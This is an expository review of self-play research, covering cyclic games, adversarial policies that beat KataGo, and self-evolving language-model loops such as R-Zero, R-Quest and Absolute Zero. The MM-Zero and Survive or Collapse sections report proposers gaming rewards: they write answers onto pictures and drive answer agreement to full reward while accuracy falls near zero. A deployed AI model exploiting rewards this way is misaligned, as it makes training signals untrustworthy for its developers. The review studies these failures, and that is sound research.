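### When beating the last player isn't progress

Self-play trains each new player to beat the one before. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, asked when this makes players better overall. Let φ(v, w) be the margin by which player v beats player w, such as v's probability of winning minus a half. A game is transitive if every player has a rating f that determines all the margins:

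φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Beating the last player then means having a higher rating, and therefore beating all the earlier players too.

In a cyclic game, each player's margins against all opponents average to zero. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, self-play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and none of the three is better overall.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under mild mathematical conditions, any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In an example with three players, B wins 90 per cent of games against A, C wins 90 per cent against B, and A wins 60 per cent against C. Each player's rating is its average margin (win rate minus 0.5) against all three players, counting a game against itself as zero. The ratings are −0.1 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C.

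| Match | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C against B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A against C | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Training that moved from A to B to C would make some real progress, since the ratings rise, but three-quarters of each winning margin is cyclic, and C still loses to A more often than not. The progress would nevertheless look rapid, and both new players would easily pass AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent test.

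Training against a fixed opponent would avoid the cycle, but the player would learn very little once it won almost every game. In the model behind Elo ratings, a small gain in skill raises the probability of winning about 25 times as much for a player that wins half its games as for one that wins 99 per cent. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always about as strong as the player.

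Another remedy is to train against a population of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins that area, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. The game is full of cycles. For example, (5, 5, 0) beats (1, 4, 5), which beats (6, 0, 4), which beats (5, 5, 0).

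Their method keeps the earlier players and trains the effective ones against opponents they already beat or tie with. If every player instead trained against opponents that beat it, the players would become more alike. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors. With the same amount of training, the populations this method produced outperformed the final player from ordinary self-play.

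Some of the benefit seems to come from keeping old players. When Balduzzi and colleagues treated all the players from one self-play run as a population, that population slightly outperformed two simpler population methods on Blotto but came last on a related game. Their theory does not cover GANs, whose two players have different roles.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

Self-play can cycle through strategies without getting stronger, yet AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture all the strategies for a game stacked by skill, with the width at each level showing how many strategies there beat one another in cycles. They argue that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everybody, and wide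 in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows again towards the top, where skill matters more than style.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, hypothetical players begin by placing stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. There are more than 2^1000 possible orders. Each player then looks up the opponent's number in a table that lists who should win, and the listed loser plays to lose. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle that long.

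Nobody would play Go like this, so the proof shows that many cycles are possible, but not that training falls into them. It also doesn't show whether cycles diminish at the highest levels of skill. To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies from nine games, mostly by running standard search programs at different strengths and with different random choices. The cyclic part was largest at intermediate skill and shrank towards the top. In Blotto, a game used more in research than for recreation, it kept growing with skill.

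They also used the sampled strategies to test how many opponents a learner needs. Starting from the weakest players, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the population with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Larger ones got stronger before they too became stuck, and above a critical size nearly all of them reached the best strategy. However, there is no practical way to calculate that size for a large game. *A-PSRO*, a later paper on learning in such games, observes that gradient-based methods often stagnate in cycles when a game has both parts.

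On this account, AlphaGo Zero could improve by playing only copies of itself because its search made it fairly strong from early on, which kept it out of the middle levels of skill, where strategies most often beat one another in cycles. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that such cycles become rare among the strongest Go strategies. The study sampled Go only on a three-by-three board, and it used conventional search programs, which are unlikely to produce very odd strategies. A strong program might still have weaknesses that only an odd strategy would expose.

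### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers trained programs, which they call adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo rather than to be better Go players in general. In a game, the adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

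The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as strong as one of the top 100 European players. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. KataGo lost because it passed too early, ending the game while it was behind under the scoring rule that computer programs use, even though it had trained under that rule.

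Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing too early, which left it about as strong as before, and trained a second adversary. This adversary won by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect.

| KataGo's search for each move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more helped it against the adversary, but even an extreme amount of search did not remove the weakness.

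Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, which creates a rock-paper-scissors cycle. KataGo, one of the strongest Go players in existence, beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversaries, and the adversaries beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues present the cycle as evidence against the idea that strong play in Go is mostly transitive. If the adversaries are placed far below the tip of the spinning top because they are not strong players, then its layers overlap, since a player from far below can beat one near the tip.

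The second adversary's strategy also works against superhuman Go programs other than KataGo, and human experts have learned to use it. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent specifically to beat a copy of AlphaZero. It won 90 per cent of games when the copy played without search and 65 per cent when the copy searched 800 positions per move.

Self-play can leave weaknesses in a program, probably because it teaches the program about the positions that good players reach. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find and fix weaknesses that are easy to discover. A weakness can survive if exposing it takes a long series of moves that a strong player would avoid, because the program rarely encounters the resulting positions and gets few results to correct its estimates of them. In the idealised theory, self-play converges to an equilibrium at which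 no opponent could exploit the player. KataGo was still far from that equilibrium after training for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

The claim that self-play surpassed human data still holds, since KataGo plays far better than any human in ordinary games. But its rating measures how well it plays against opponents like those it has met, and is a poor guide to how badly it could do against a new kind of opponent.

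### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers responded by adding the adversary to the training games, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences more systematically. One replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer, the kind of network language models use, to test whether the weakness came from the network's design. The goal was a program that makes no mistakes a human could easily correct, and that no opponent trained with modest computing power can reliably beat. None of the defences achieved this. A defence could stop the original attack, but new attacks of the same cyclic kind still worked against every defended program.

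Such defences should succeed easily in Go, because the programs have a huge margin over humans to spare, the game is adversarial by nature, and playing well against unusual opponents doesn't require playing worse against normal ones. The failures suggest that a program that learns to beat one exploit learns less about related ones than a human player might expect. A larger and more varied population of opponents might still produce a working defence. In Czarnecki and colleagues' terms, the critical population size for Go may be much larger than the smooth rating curves implied.

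### Whether the skill leaves the game

AlphaZero's learning method worked in three games, but its skill in one did not carry over to another. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The hide-and-seek agents' earlier training helped them little on most new tasks, even though those tasks were set in the same simulated world.

Self-play might improve language models at more than the game they train on, because the same model can also answer questions about other subjects. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on multi-turn zero-sum games and tested them on reasoning. According to its title, such play "incentivizes reasoning". If that is right, training on a narrow task that can be scored exactly could improve abilities that can't be scored that way, which the board-game programs never showed.

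Results within the games can't show whether a model has learned to reason better. As with hide-and-seek, the players' rewards don't indicate whether they are improving, and the rules reward any winning strategy, whether or not it involves careful reasoning. Tests outside the games are therefore essential, but even a gain on those tests could have several causes. Because the model starts with everything it learned from human text, play might teach it a new way to reason or only make it use a familiar one more often.

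Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations. Giving another copy of the model the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems would show whether the opponent matters. Allowing each model many attempts at every question would show whether play had enabled the model to solve new problems. A higher score on a single attempt wouldn't show this, since Song and colleagues' self-trained model improved when allowed a few attempts per question but got worse when allowed many.

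## Language models that set and mark their own problems

In Go, the rules determine the winner even when one program plays both sides. A language model that makes up its own mathematics problems has no such rules, and its problems come without an answer key. R-Zero has the solver answer each problem several times and treats the most common answer as correct. Several later systems have copied or tried to repair this design.

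### How R-Zero works

Huang and colleagues start with two copies of the same language model. One becomes the proposer and the other the solver. The proposer's instructions ask for new problems in the style of a mathematics competition. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and the proposer earns most when exactly half of the answers agree on the most common one.
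2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. A filter keeps the questions whose most common answer appeared three to seven times.
4. The solver trains on these questions. An answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0.

If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

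r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − |C|/B)

The last term is a penalty for repetition. B is the number of questions in the batch, and |C| is the size of the group of similarly worded questions that this one belongs to. Without that penalty, the rewards are:

| Answers that agree | Proposer's reward | Does the solver train on the question? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | No |
| 8 of 10 | 0.4 | No |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
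| 5 of 10 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 of 10 | 0.4 | No |

The preference for an even split has a theoretical basis. When rewards are 0 or 1, the solver's room for improvement on a question is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its chance of earning a 1. This bound is largest at p = 1/2. But the improvement is in matching the label, which helps only if the label is right.

### How a wrong majority becomes a wrong label

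Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, prints some questions from a run of R-Zero. One asks for the smallest positive integer n such that xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by x⁴ + 1. The answer is 7, because

x⁷ + x⁶ + … + x + 1 = (x⁴ + 1)(x³ + x² + x + 1)

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 7, but five of the solver's ten answers are 3, three are 7 and two are 8. Exactly half of the answers agree on the most common answer, 3, so the proposer gets the full reward of 1, and the filter keeps the question and labels it 3. When the solver trains on the question, an answer of 3 earns 1 and an answer of 7 earns nothing. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their question and lowers the rest, so the solver becomes less likely to give the correct answer.

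If the solver had answered 7 five times and 3 three times, the proposer's reward and the filter's decision would have been the same, and nothing else in the loop would have distinguished the two cases.

The filter makes wrong labels more likely than they would be in a random set of questions. If nine answers in ten agree, the label is probably right, but the filter discards the question as too easy. It also discards questions on which hardly any answers agree, which removes some of the worst labels. The remaining questions are ones the solver answers inconsistently, and their labels come from the same solver.

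### The first gains

R-Zero worked well at first. Huang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 48.06 in the first round, then to 48.44 and 49.07 in the next two. Three other small models gained between 2 and 5 points. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on three general reasoning tests also rose, from 26.34 to 31.15, although the proposer wrote only mathematics problems.

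Part of R-Zero's improvement didn't depend on training the proposer. When the solver practised on questions from an untrained proposer, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.01, achieving roughly a third of R-Zero's total gain. The eight-billion-parameter version achieved about two thirds of its gain this way. Training the proposer helped both models, but by quite different amounts.

The score of Qwen3-4B-Base dropped to 46.52 in the fourth round. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had peaked after one round, and one with 1.7 billion after two. The larger models improved for longer, but all three eventually declined. They still scored higher than at the start.

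The labels became less accurate with each round. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that measure, the share of correct labels fell from 79 to 69 to 63 per cent. A second check with Gemini, on a different sample, gave lower figures for the four-billion-parameter model, which fell from 71.0 to 56.2, 48.8 and 42.2 per cent over four rounds.

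Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, because the smallest model peaked when 70.6 per cent of its labels were right, whereas the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8 per cent. But the smallest model's score fell while it was training on the next round's questions, for which only 53.4 per cent of labels were right. The difference between 53.4 and 48.8 per cent is much smaller, and a larger model may tolerate more errors. Huang and colleagues also suggest a form of model collapse as a possible cause.

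Performance was worse when the two roles shared one network. That version's score peaked at 47.31 after one round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, with only about a third of its labels correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model may be overconfident in its answers to questions it wrote itself.

### Ten rounds instead of four

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds. The model's average score on the same seven benchmarks rose from 46.17 before the first round to 49.10 by the third, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth, 11.57 points below where it started.

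The same model's starting score is 3.6 points higher here than in the original paper. The two teams used different models to check answers against the benchmarks' answer keys, which might account for some of the difference. R-Zero's peak gain was also smaller here, at 2.93 points compared with about 6.5 in the original paper. Scores are therefore best compared within one paper, but the fall in the later rounds is far too large for a different checking model to explain.

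Li and colleagues found that many of the questions had no proper answer. For example, another of the R-Zero questions that Mishra prints asks for the smallest positive integer n such that xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1, but no such n exists. Dividing xⁿ by x² + x + 1 leaves a remainder of 1, x or −x − 1, depending on n, so dividing xⁿ + 1 leaves 2, x + 1 or −x, which is never zero. The solver will still produce numbers, and if enough of them agree, the number they agree on becomes the label.

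Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, to judge 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.64 per cent were valid. The filter was supposed to remove bad questions, but it selects questions that produce disagreement, and questions with contradictions or missing conditions tend to do that.

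To test whether invalid questions did any harm, they trained the solver on two sets of 1,273 questions, which had the same 766 valid questions in common. The other 507 were invalid in one set. In the other set, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The untrained model scored 46.17. Training on the set with invalid questions raised the score only to 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91.

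This is the paper's best evidence about causes, because only the questions change between the training runs. But the repaired set also has 507 more usable questions, so some of the 3.37 points may come from extra good practice rather than from removing the harm done by invalid questions. A third run on the 766 valid questions alone would have helped to separate the two effects.

The proposer's questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5 per cent of a sample of 200 training questions from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it groups questions by wording, which split the most common type into 22 groups. If one type makes up 30 per cent of a batch, each question of that type loses 0.3 from its reward when they are all in one group, but only about 0.014 when they are split evenly into 22.

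By the tenth round, the vote, which selects the solver's most common answer, was right only 2.06 per cent of the time, even on valid questions.

### Teaching the solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, keeps the majority vote but adds two checks on the questions. Before self-play begins, the solver learns to reply "INVALID" when a question is flawed. It receives a reward of 1 for a right answer or a justified rejection, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and usually 0 for anything else.

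During self-play, the solver first gives nine responses to each new question with the option of rejecting it. Let u be the share that reject it. If u is above a half, the proposer's reward is

1/2 − u

which is negative. Otherwise the solver answers the question ten more times without that option, and the reward is

N × min(s, 1 − s)

where s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. N is 1 if the question is new and 0 if it repeats another. So a question that seven of the nine responses reject costs the proposer 0.28, while a new and apparently valid question that splits the solver evenly earns 0.5.

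A frozen copy of the original model decides whether a question is new by comparing it with eight others drawn at random from the batch, and rejects it if any of them match. If a fraction q of the batch is of the same type, the chance of passing is about (1 − q)⁸, which is 43 per cent when q is 10 per cent and 6 per cent when q is 30 per cent. Questions of a rare type can therefore still pass, but they soon earn little reward if the type becomes common.

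With these checks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 51.92 after ten rounds, 5.75 points above the untrained model and 17.32 above R-Zero at the same stage. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5 per cent of the proposer's questions were valid. Performance eventually collapsed when the validity check was removed. Removing the novelty check caused a gentler decline, and performance stayed above that of the untrained model, so flawed questions seem to have done more harm than repetitive ones.

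R-Quest still relies on outside labels, however. To teach the solver which questions to reject, GPT-5.6-Sol labelled 1,943 training examples, 1,141 of them as invalid, and supplied reference answers for the valid ones. Li and colleagues emphasise that self-play needs no further calls to a stronger model, but these examples make up 10 per cent of the solver's training data in every round, so the loop keeps receiving a signal that neither player can alter.

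The labelled examples alone raised the mathematics score by only 0.9 points, so R-Quest isn't just learning a stronger model's answers. The examples seem mainly to help the solver judge whether questions are valid, though its judgement is still rather rough. On 297 held-out questions, the solver after ten rounds rejected 86 per cent of the invalid ones but also about 40 per cent of the valid ones. GPT-5.6-Sol also supplied the verdicts in the later validity checks, so R-Quest was assessed by the same model it had learned to satisfy. This weakens the validity results but doesn't affect the benchmark scores.

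Voting also remained unreliable in R-Quest. In the tenth round, the most common answer to a valid question was right 54.69 per cent of the time, compared with 2.06 per cent for R-Zero.

### Keeping the questions varied

Mishra's system, Prism, tackles the narrowing of the questions with a map of mathematics problems grouped by content. A separate model converts about 12,500 problems from the training set of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, into lists of numbers that represent their content. An algorithm then divides the problems into 128 clusters. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of these clusters, and R-Zero's into only 65. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them were polynomial puzzles like the two above.

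Prism pays the proposer extra for questions in neglected clusters. With p again the share of the solver's answers that agree, the reward is

r = g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄))

where n counts recent questions in this question's cluster and n̄ is the average count over all clusters. The function g is 1 when p is 0.75, shrinks on either side, and is 0 when p is below 0.5 or above 0.9. At the ideal difficulty, a question in an unvisited cluster earns 6, one in an average cluster 2.84, and one in a cluster with three times the average count 1.25. The counts carry over from round to round, whereas R-Zero's penalty looks only at the current batch.

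Prism's questions covered 107 clusters. Its solver, also built on Qwen3-4B-Base, beat R-Zero on all seven benchmarks. The margin was 3.98 points on one set of school competition problems and 1.42 points on MATH-500.

The comparison of scores is weaker evidence than the comparison of questions. Mishra says the R-Zero results come from a new run under the same conditions as Prism, but all seven scores match those in the original R-Zero paper to the last digit. A difference of 1.42 points on MATH-500 is only about seven problems. When Mishra set the weight on variety to 1 or 8 instead of 5, Prism scored below R-Zero. Prism's target is also three-quarters agreement, compared with half for R-Zero, which probably makes its labels more reliable. The tests of Prism's components don't separate the effect of this change from that of the reward for variety.

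Still, Mishra found the same narrowing as Li and colleagues, even though their measures were quite different, with one based on clusters of numbers and the other on a strong model's reading of each question. Their remedies also share a limit. When Li and colleagues compared each question with sixteen others instead of eight, the questions became more varied but the solver did worse. They suggest that a strict check also removes harder versions of familiar problems, which a learner may need.

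Prism also uses outside data, as Mishra acknowledges, because people wrote the problems that define its map. The map can't reward kinds of mathematics that those problems leave out.

### Problems with pictures

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. The proposer describes a picture, such as a chart, and writes an easy question with its answer and a hard question without one. A third player, the coder, writes a program that draws the picture. The solver then answers both questions. If its answers to the easy question match the proposer's, the picture probably fits the description. The label for the hard question is again the solver's most common answer.

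The program either draws a picture or fails, which gives the loop a small outside check, but a successful drawing doesn't show whether the answer to the hard question is right.

MM-Zero trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, for five rounds. The model's average score on ten visual benchmarks started at 50.7 and rose to 53.0, 53.1, 54.1, 54.2 and 54.5 over successive rounds. (The paper's text gives 56.6 for the fifth round, but the ten scores in its table average 54.5.) The model was still improving when the run ended, though 2.3 of the 3.8 points came in the first round. The other two models were trained for only three rounds. The one with four billion parameters made no progress after the first round, and the one with seven billion levelled off after the second.

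Even this short run depended on carefully designed rewards. When the researchers removed the penalty for overusing one kind of picture, the questions shifted towards pictures that are easy to draw, such as histograms, and by the third round the model was worse than at the start. When they removed a cap on the reward for easy questions, the pictures increasingly had the answers written on them.

### What a rise over a few rounds can show

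The runs differ in length, and a "round" isn't a fixed amount of training, so the table also gives the number of steps the solver trained for during self-play.

| System and model | Rounds | Solver's training steps | Best round | Last round compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, original test, Qwen3-4B-Base | 4 | 60 | 3 | +3.94 |
| R-Zero, longer test, Qwen3-4B-Base | 10 | 150 | 3 | −11.57 |
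| R-Quest, Qwen3-4B-Base | 10 | 150 | 10 | +5.75 |
| MM-Zero, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 5 | 100 | 5 | +3.8 |

Scores rose in each of R-Zero's first three rounds, the questions got harder and general reasoning improved, but the labels and questions were already deteriorating. The benchmark scores did not reflect this until later. MM-Zero's five rising scores could therefore be followed by further progress, a plateau or a collapse in the sixth round. The same is true of Prism's four rounds, though its questions showed no sign of the narrowing that accompanied R-Zero's decline.

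R-Quest's ten good rounds are stronger evidence, since it kept going for seven rounds past the point at which R-Zero failed. But most of its gain came early. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, and the next five raised that by 0.28 points. With one model and differences this small, it is hard to tell slow improvement from a noisy plateau. R-Quest has shown that a loop of this kind can avoid collapse for ten rounds, which is useful but falls short of showing continued improvement.

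J-Zero, whose judge learns along with the players, also lasted ten rounds, longer than R-Zero and other methods. J-Zero's solver trains on the questions whose answers get the most varied scores from the judge. Chu and colleagues call this training from zero data, although the judge had already learned from outside preference data. Both loops that lasted ten rounds thus began with judgement from outside the model being trained, while R-Zero had only the solver's own votes.

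## Language models whose answers are checked from outside

R-Zero declined as its questions got worse and the solver's votes became a less reliable answer key. A Python interpreter or proof checker gives the same result even if most of the solver's answers share a mistake, so loops that use one should avoid this kind of decline. They could still stop improving if the proposer runs out of useful problems, or if training only helps the solver find answers it could already reach with enough attempts.

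### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues start the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model then writes new programs, and Python checks that each one runs without errors and gives the same output on two runs. A further check rejects programs that use certain risky packages. Valid programs join a collection. Each prompt for a new task includes a few of them, with instructions to produce something different.

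Python also checks the solver's answers, and it can accept correct answers that the proposer didn't supply. If the task is to find an input that makes a program output 1, any input that does so counts as correct. If the task is to write a program from examples, the solver is given half of the input-output pairs and its program must also work on the other half, so a program that only listed the given outputs would fail.

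Zhao and colleagues trained several small open models this way and tested them on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average scores before and after training.

| Model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
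| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The models practised only on code, so their improvement in mathematics came from practice on a different kind of task. Models trained on existing collections of coding problems improved in mathematics by only 0.65 points on average. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had learned from 57,000 mathematics problems.

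The overall score averages code and mathematics, which favours a model that is fairly good at both. In mathematics alone, three of the four models trained on mathematics problems beat Absolute Zero's 39.1, scoring between 41.6 and 45.8. Some of the improvement probably came from bringing out abilities the model already had. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a sibling model trained to follow instructions, scored 37.0 in mathematics without any self-play. Absolute Zero raised the coding model from well below that score to slightly above it.

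Training the proposer contributed little. In a test on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model, training only the solver role raised the overall score from 39.8 to 45.4, and training both roles raised it to 46.8, so about four fifths of the gain came without the proposer learning to challenge the solver. Hiding the earlier examples from the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the score from 46.8 to 43.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples make the questions more varied.

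The runs give mixed evidence of a plateau. On tests that closely resembled the training tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving.

### Whether the trained models solve anything new

Researchers use pass@k to test whether a model has learned to solve new problems. It is the probability that the model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, they let the model answer n times, count the c correct answers and calculate

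pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78.

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and a harder one 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 95 per cent and zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 26 to 47.5 per cent. But if each model gets 200 attempts at the harder problem, the original has a 98 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and the trained model has none.

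Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, made this comparison for Absolute Zero, using the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding models. The trained models did better than the originals with few attempts but worse with many, on tests that included coding problems and AIME, a school mathematics competition. The originals' advantage was not statistically significant, so Absolute Zero may not have narrowed the models' abilities, but the experiment found no sign that it had widened them. Many attempts also make lucky guesses more likely, particularly on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

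Chae and colleagues add a theoretical argument that self-play of this kind can't go beyond the original model. They describe a training step as

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × w(x, y) / Z(x)

Here w is larger for answers that earned more reward, and Z keeps the total probability at 1. Multiplying zero by w gives zero, so if the original model gives an answer y zero probability, y stays at zero however long training runs and whatever questions the proposer writes.

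This version of the argument rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some positive probability. Chae and colleagues also consider answers whose original probability is below some tiny threshold. They argue that each training step can multiply the total probability of these answers by no more than a fixed factor, so the total stays negligible. But if that factor were 1.2, a hundred steps could multiply it by about 83 million. The argument also treats each question separately, but training a network on one question changes its answers to others. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem, though it covers only two small models.

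Their other results suggest why progress might slow. The proposer's questions got harder during training, as intended, but the model's word choice became less varied, which leaves fewer unusual answers for the verifier to reward. Variety fell more slowly in the 3-billion-parameter model when the researchers stopped training the proposer. Chae and colleagues also tried a reward that, like R-Zero's, peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and it lowered accuracy by 2 per cent.

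### Checking the questions as well as the answers

Absolute Zero uses Python both to reject faulty questions and to mark answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two uses to see which one keeps training stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs in two settings, one using Python and the other using a tiny language with fifteen operators, such as addition and maximum, in which every valid program returns a single whole number.

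A filter admitted a question to the training data only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward was based either on the interpreter's output or on agreement, the share of sixteen answers that matched. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver got more answers wrong. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the interpreter's output or, in other runs, from the output the proposer had supplied. The table shows final accuracy for the seven combinations that Pu and colleagues ran. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the tiny language.

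| Filter | Solver's reward | Basis of proposer's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Interpreter | Proposer's claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.38 |
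| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the filter improved, and every run without it ended far below the untrained model, regardless of the rewards used. Pu and colleagues call this collapse irreversible, though they don't report any run that restored the filter afterwards.

Training collapsed when the reward was agreement among 16 attempts. An answer shared by 10 of them receives 0.625 and one shared by 3 receives 0.19, whether or not either is right. Training therefore favours the more common answer until all 16 attempts agree. Every attempt then receives 1, and because training depends on differences in reward among the attempts, the reward no longer pushes the model to change. Within about 200 steps, the average reward was close to 1 while accuracy was close to 0.

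When the interpreter marked the answers, the problem was that the proposer came to write programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stores items. The recorded output of such a program is partly arbitrary, so the solver learns nothing reliable by matching it. In the tiny language, which doesn't allow such programs, the solvers marked by the interpreter stayed near their starting level without a filter. The claim that collapse occurs regardless of the rewards therefore holds only for Python.

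With the filter on, replacing the interpreter's marks with majority voting lowered Python accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.67. Voting worked far better here than in R-Zero, apparently because the interpreter had already removed the questions with no definite answer. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that flawed questions do more harm than repetitive ones. But no simple program can tell whether a mathematics question in ordinary language has a definite answer.

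Surprisingly, without the filter and with agreement as the solver's reward, the model collapsed faster on Python when the proposer's reward used the interpreter than when it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the interpreter-based reward led the proposer to write cleaner programs, on which sixteen answers could more easily agree, whether right or wrong. The results in the tiny language complicate this explanation, because the run with the interpreter-based reward ended higher there, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

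Letting a small share of faulty programs through the filter did damage that ordinary testing could miss. The researchers repeated the Python run that used agreement and the proposer's own claims, but let through a fixed share of the faulty programs. When 5 per cent got through, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training questions grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test questions of the same kind barely changed. When 40 per cent got through, accuracy on those test questions fell to 0.004, while the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level.

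In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5 per cent. By step 500, accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for a run whose filter stayed strict. The same leak had done little harm when present from the start, so results may vary a good deal from run to run.

Even a strict filter didn't prevent a plateau. When the interpreter marked everything, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was supplying new problems. It then rose more slowly as the solver practised on stored problems, and stopped rising after about step 440. Late in the run that combined the strict filter with agreement rewards, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's outputs were entering the training data. Letting in faulty programs didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

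### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the proposer useful over a much longer run. They gave their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), a fixed set of 3,323 mathematical statements, without proofs, to prove in Lean, the proof checker in Schaul's example. The statements range from school to undergraduate mathematics, and the researchers had removed the easiest ones.

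The solver, the proposer and a third player called the guide all begin as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model that already specialises in Lean. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target statement that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a related statement that should be easier.
2. The solver tries to prove each target and each new statement eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
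3. The guide scores each new statement for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its wording.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of statements that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed on a new statement, the proposer's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

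R_solve = 1 − s

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

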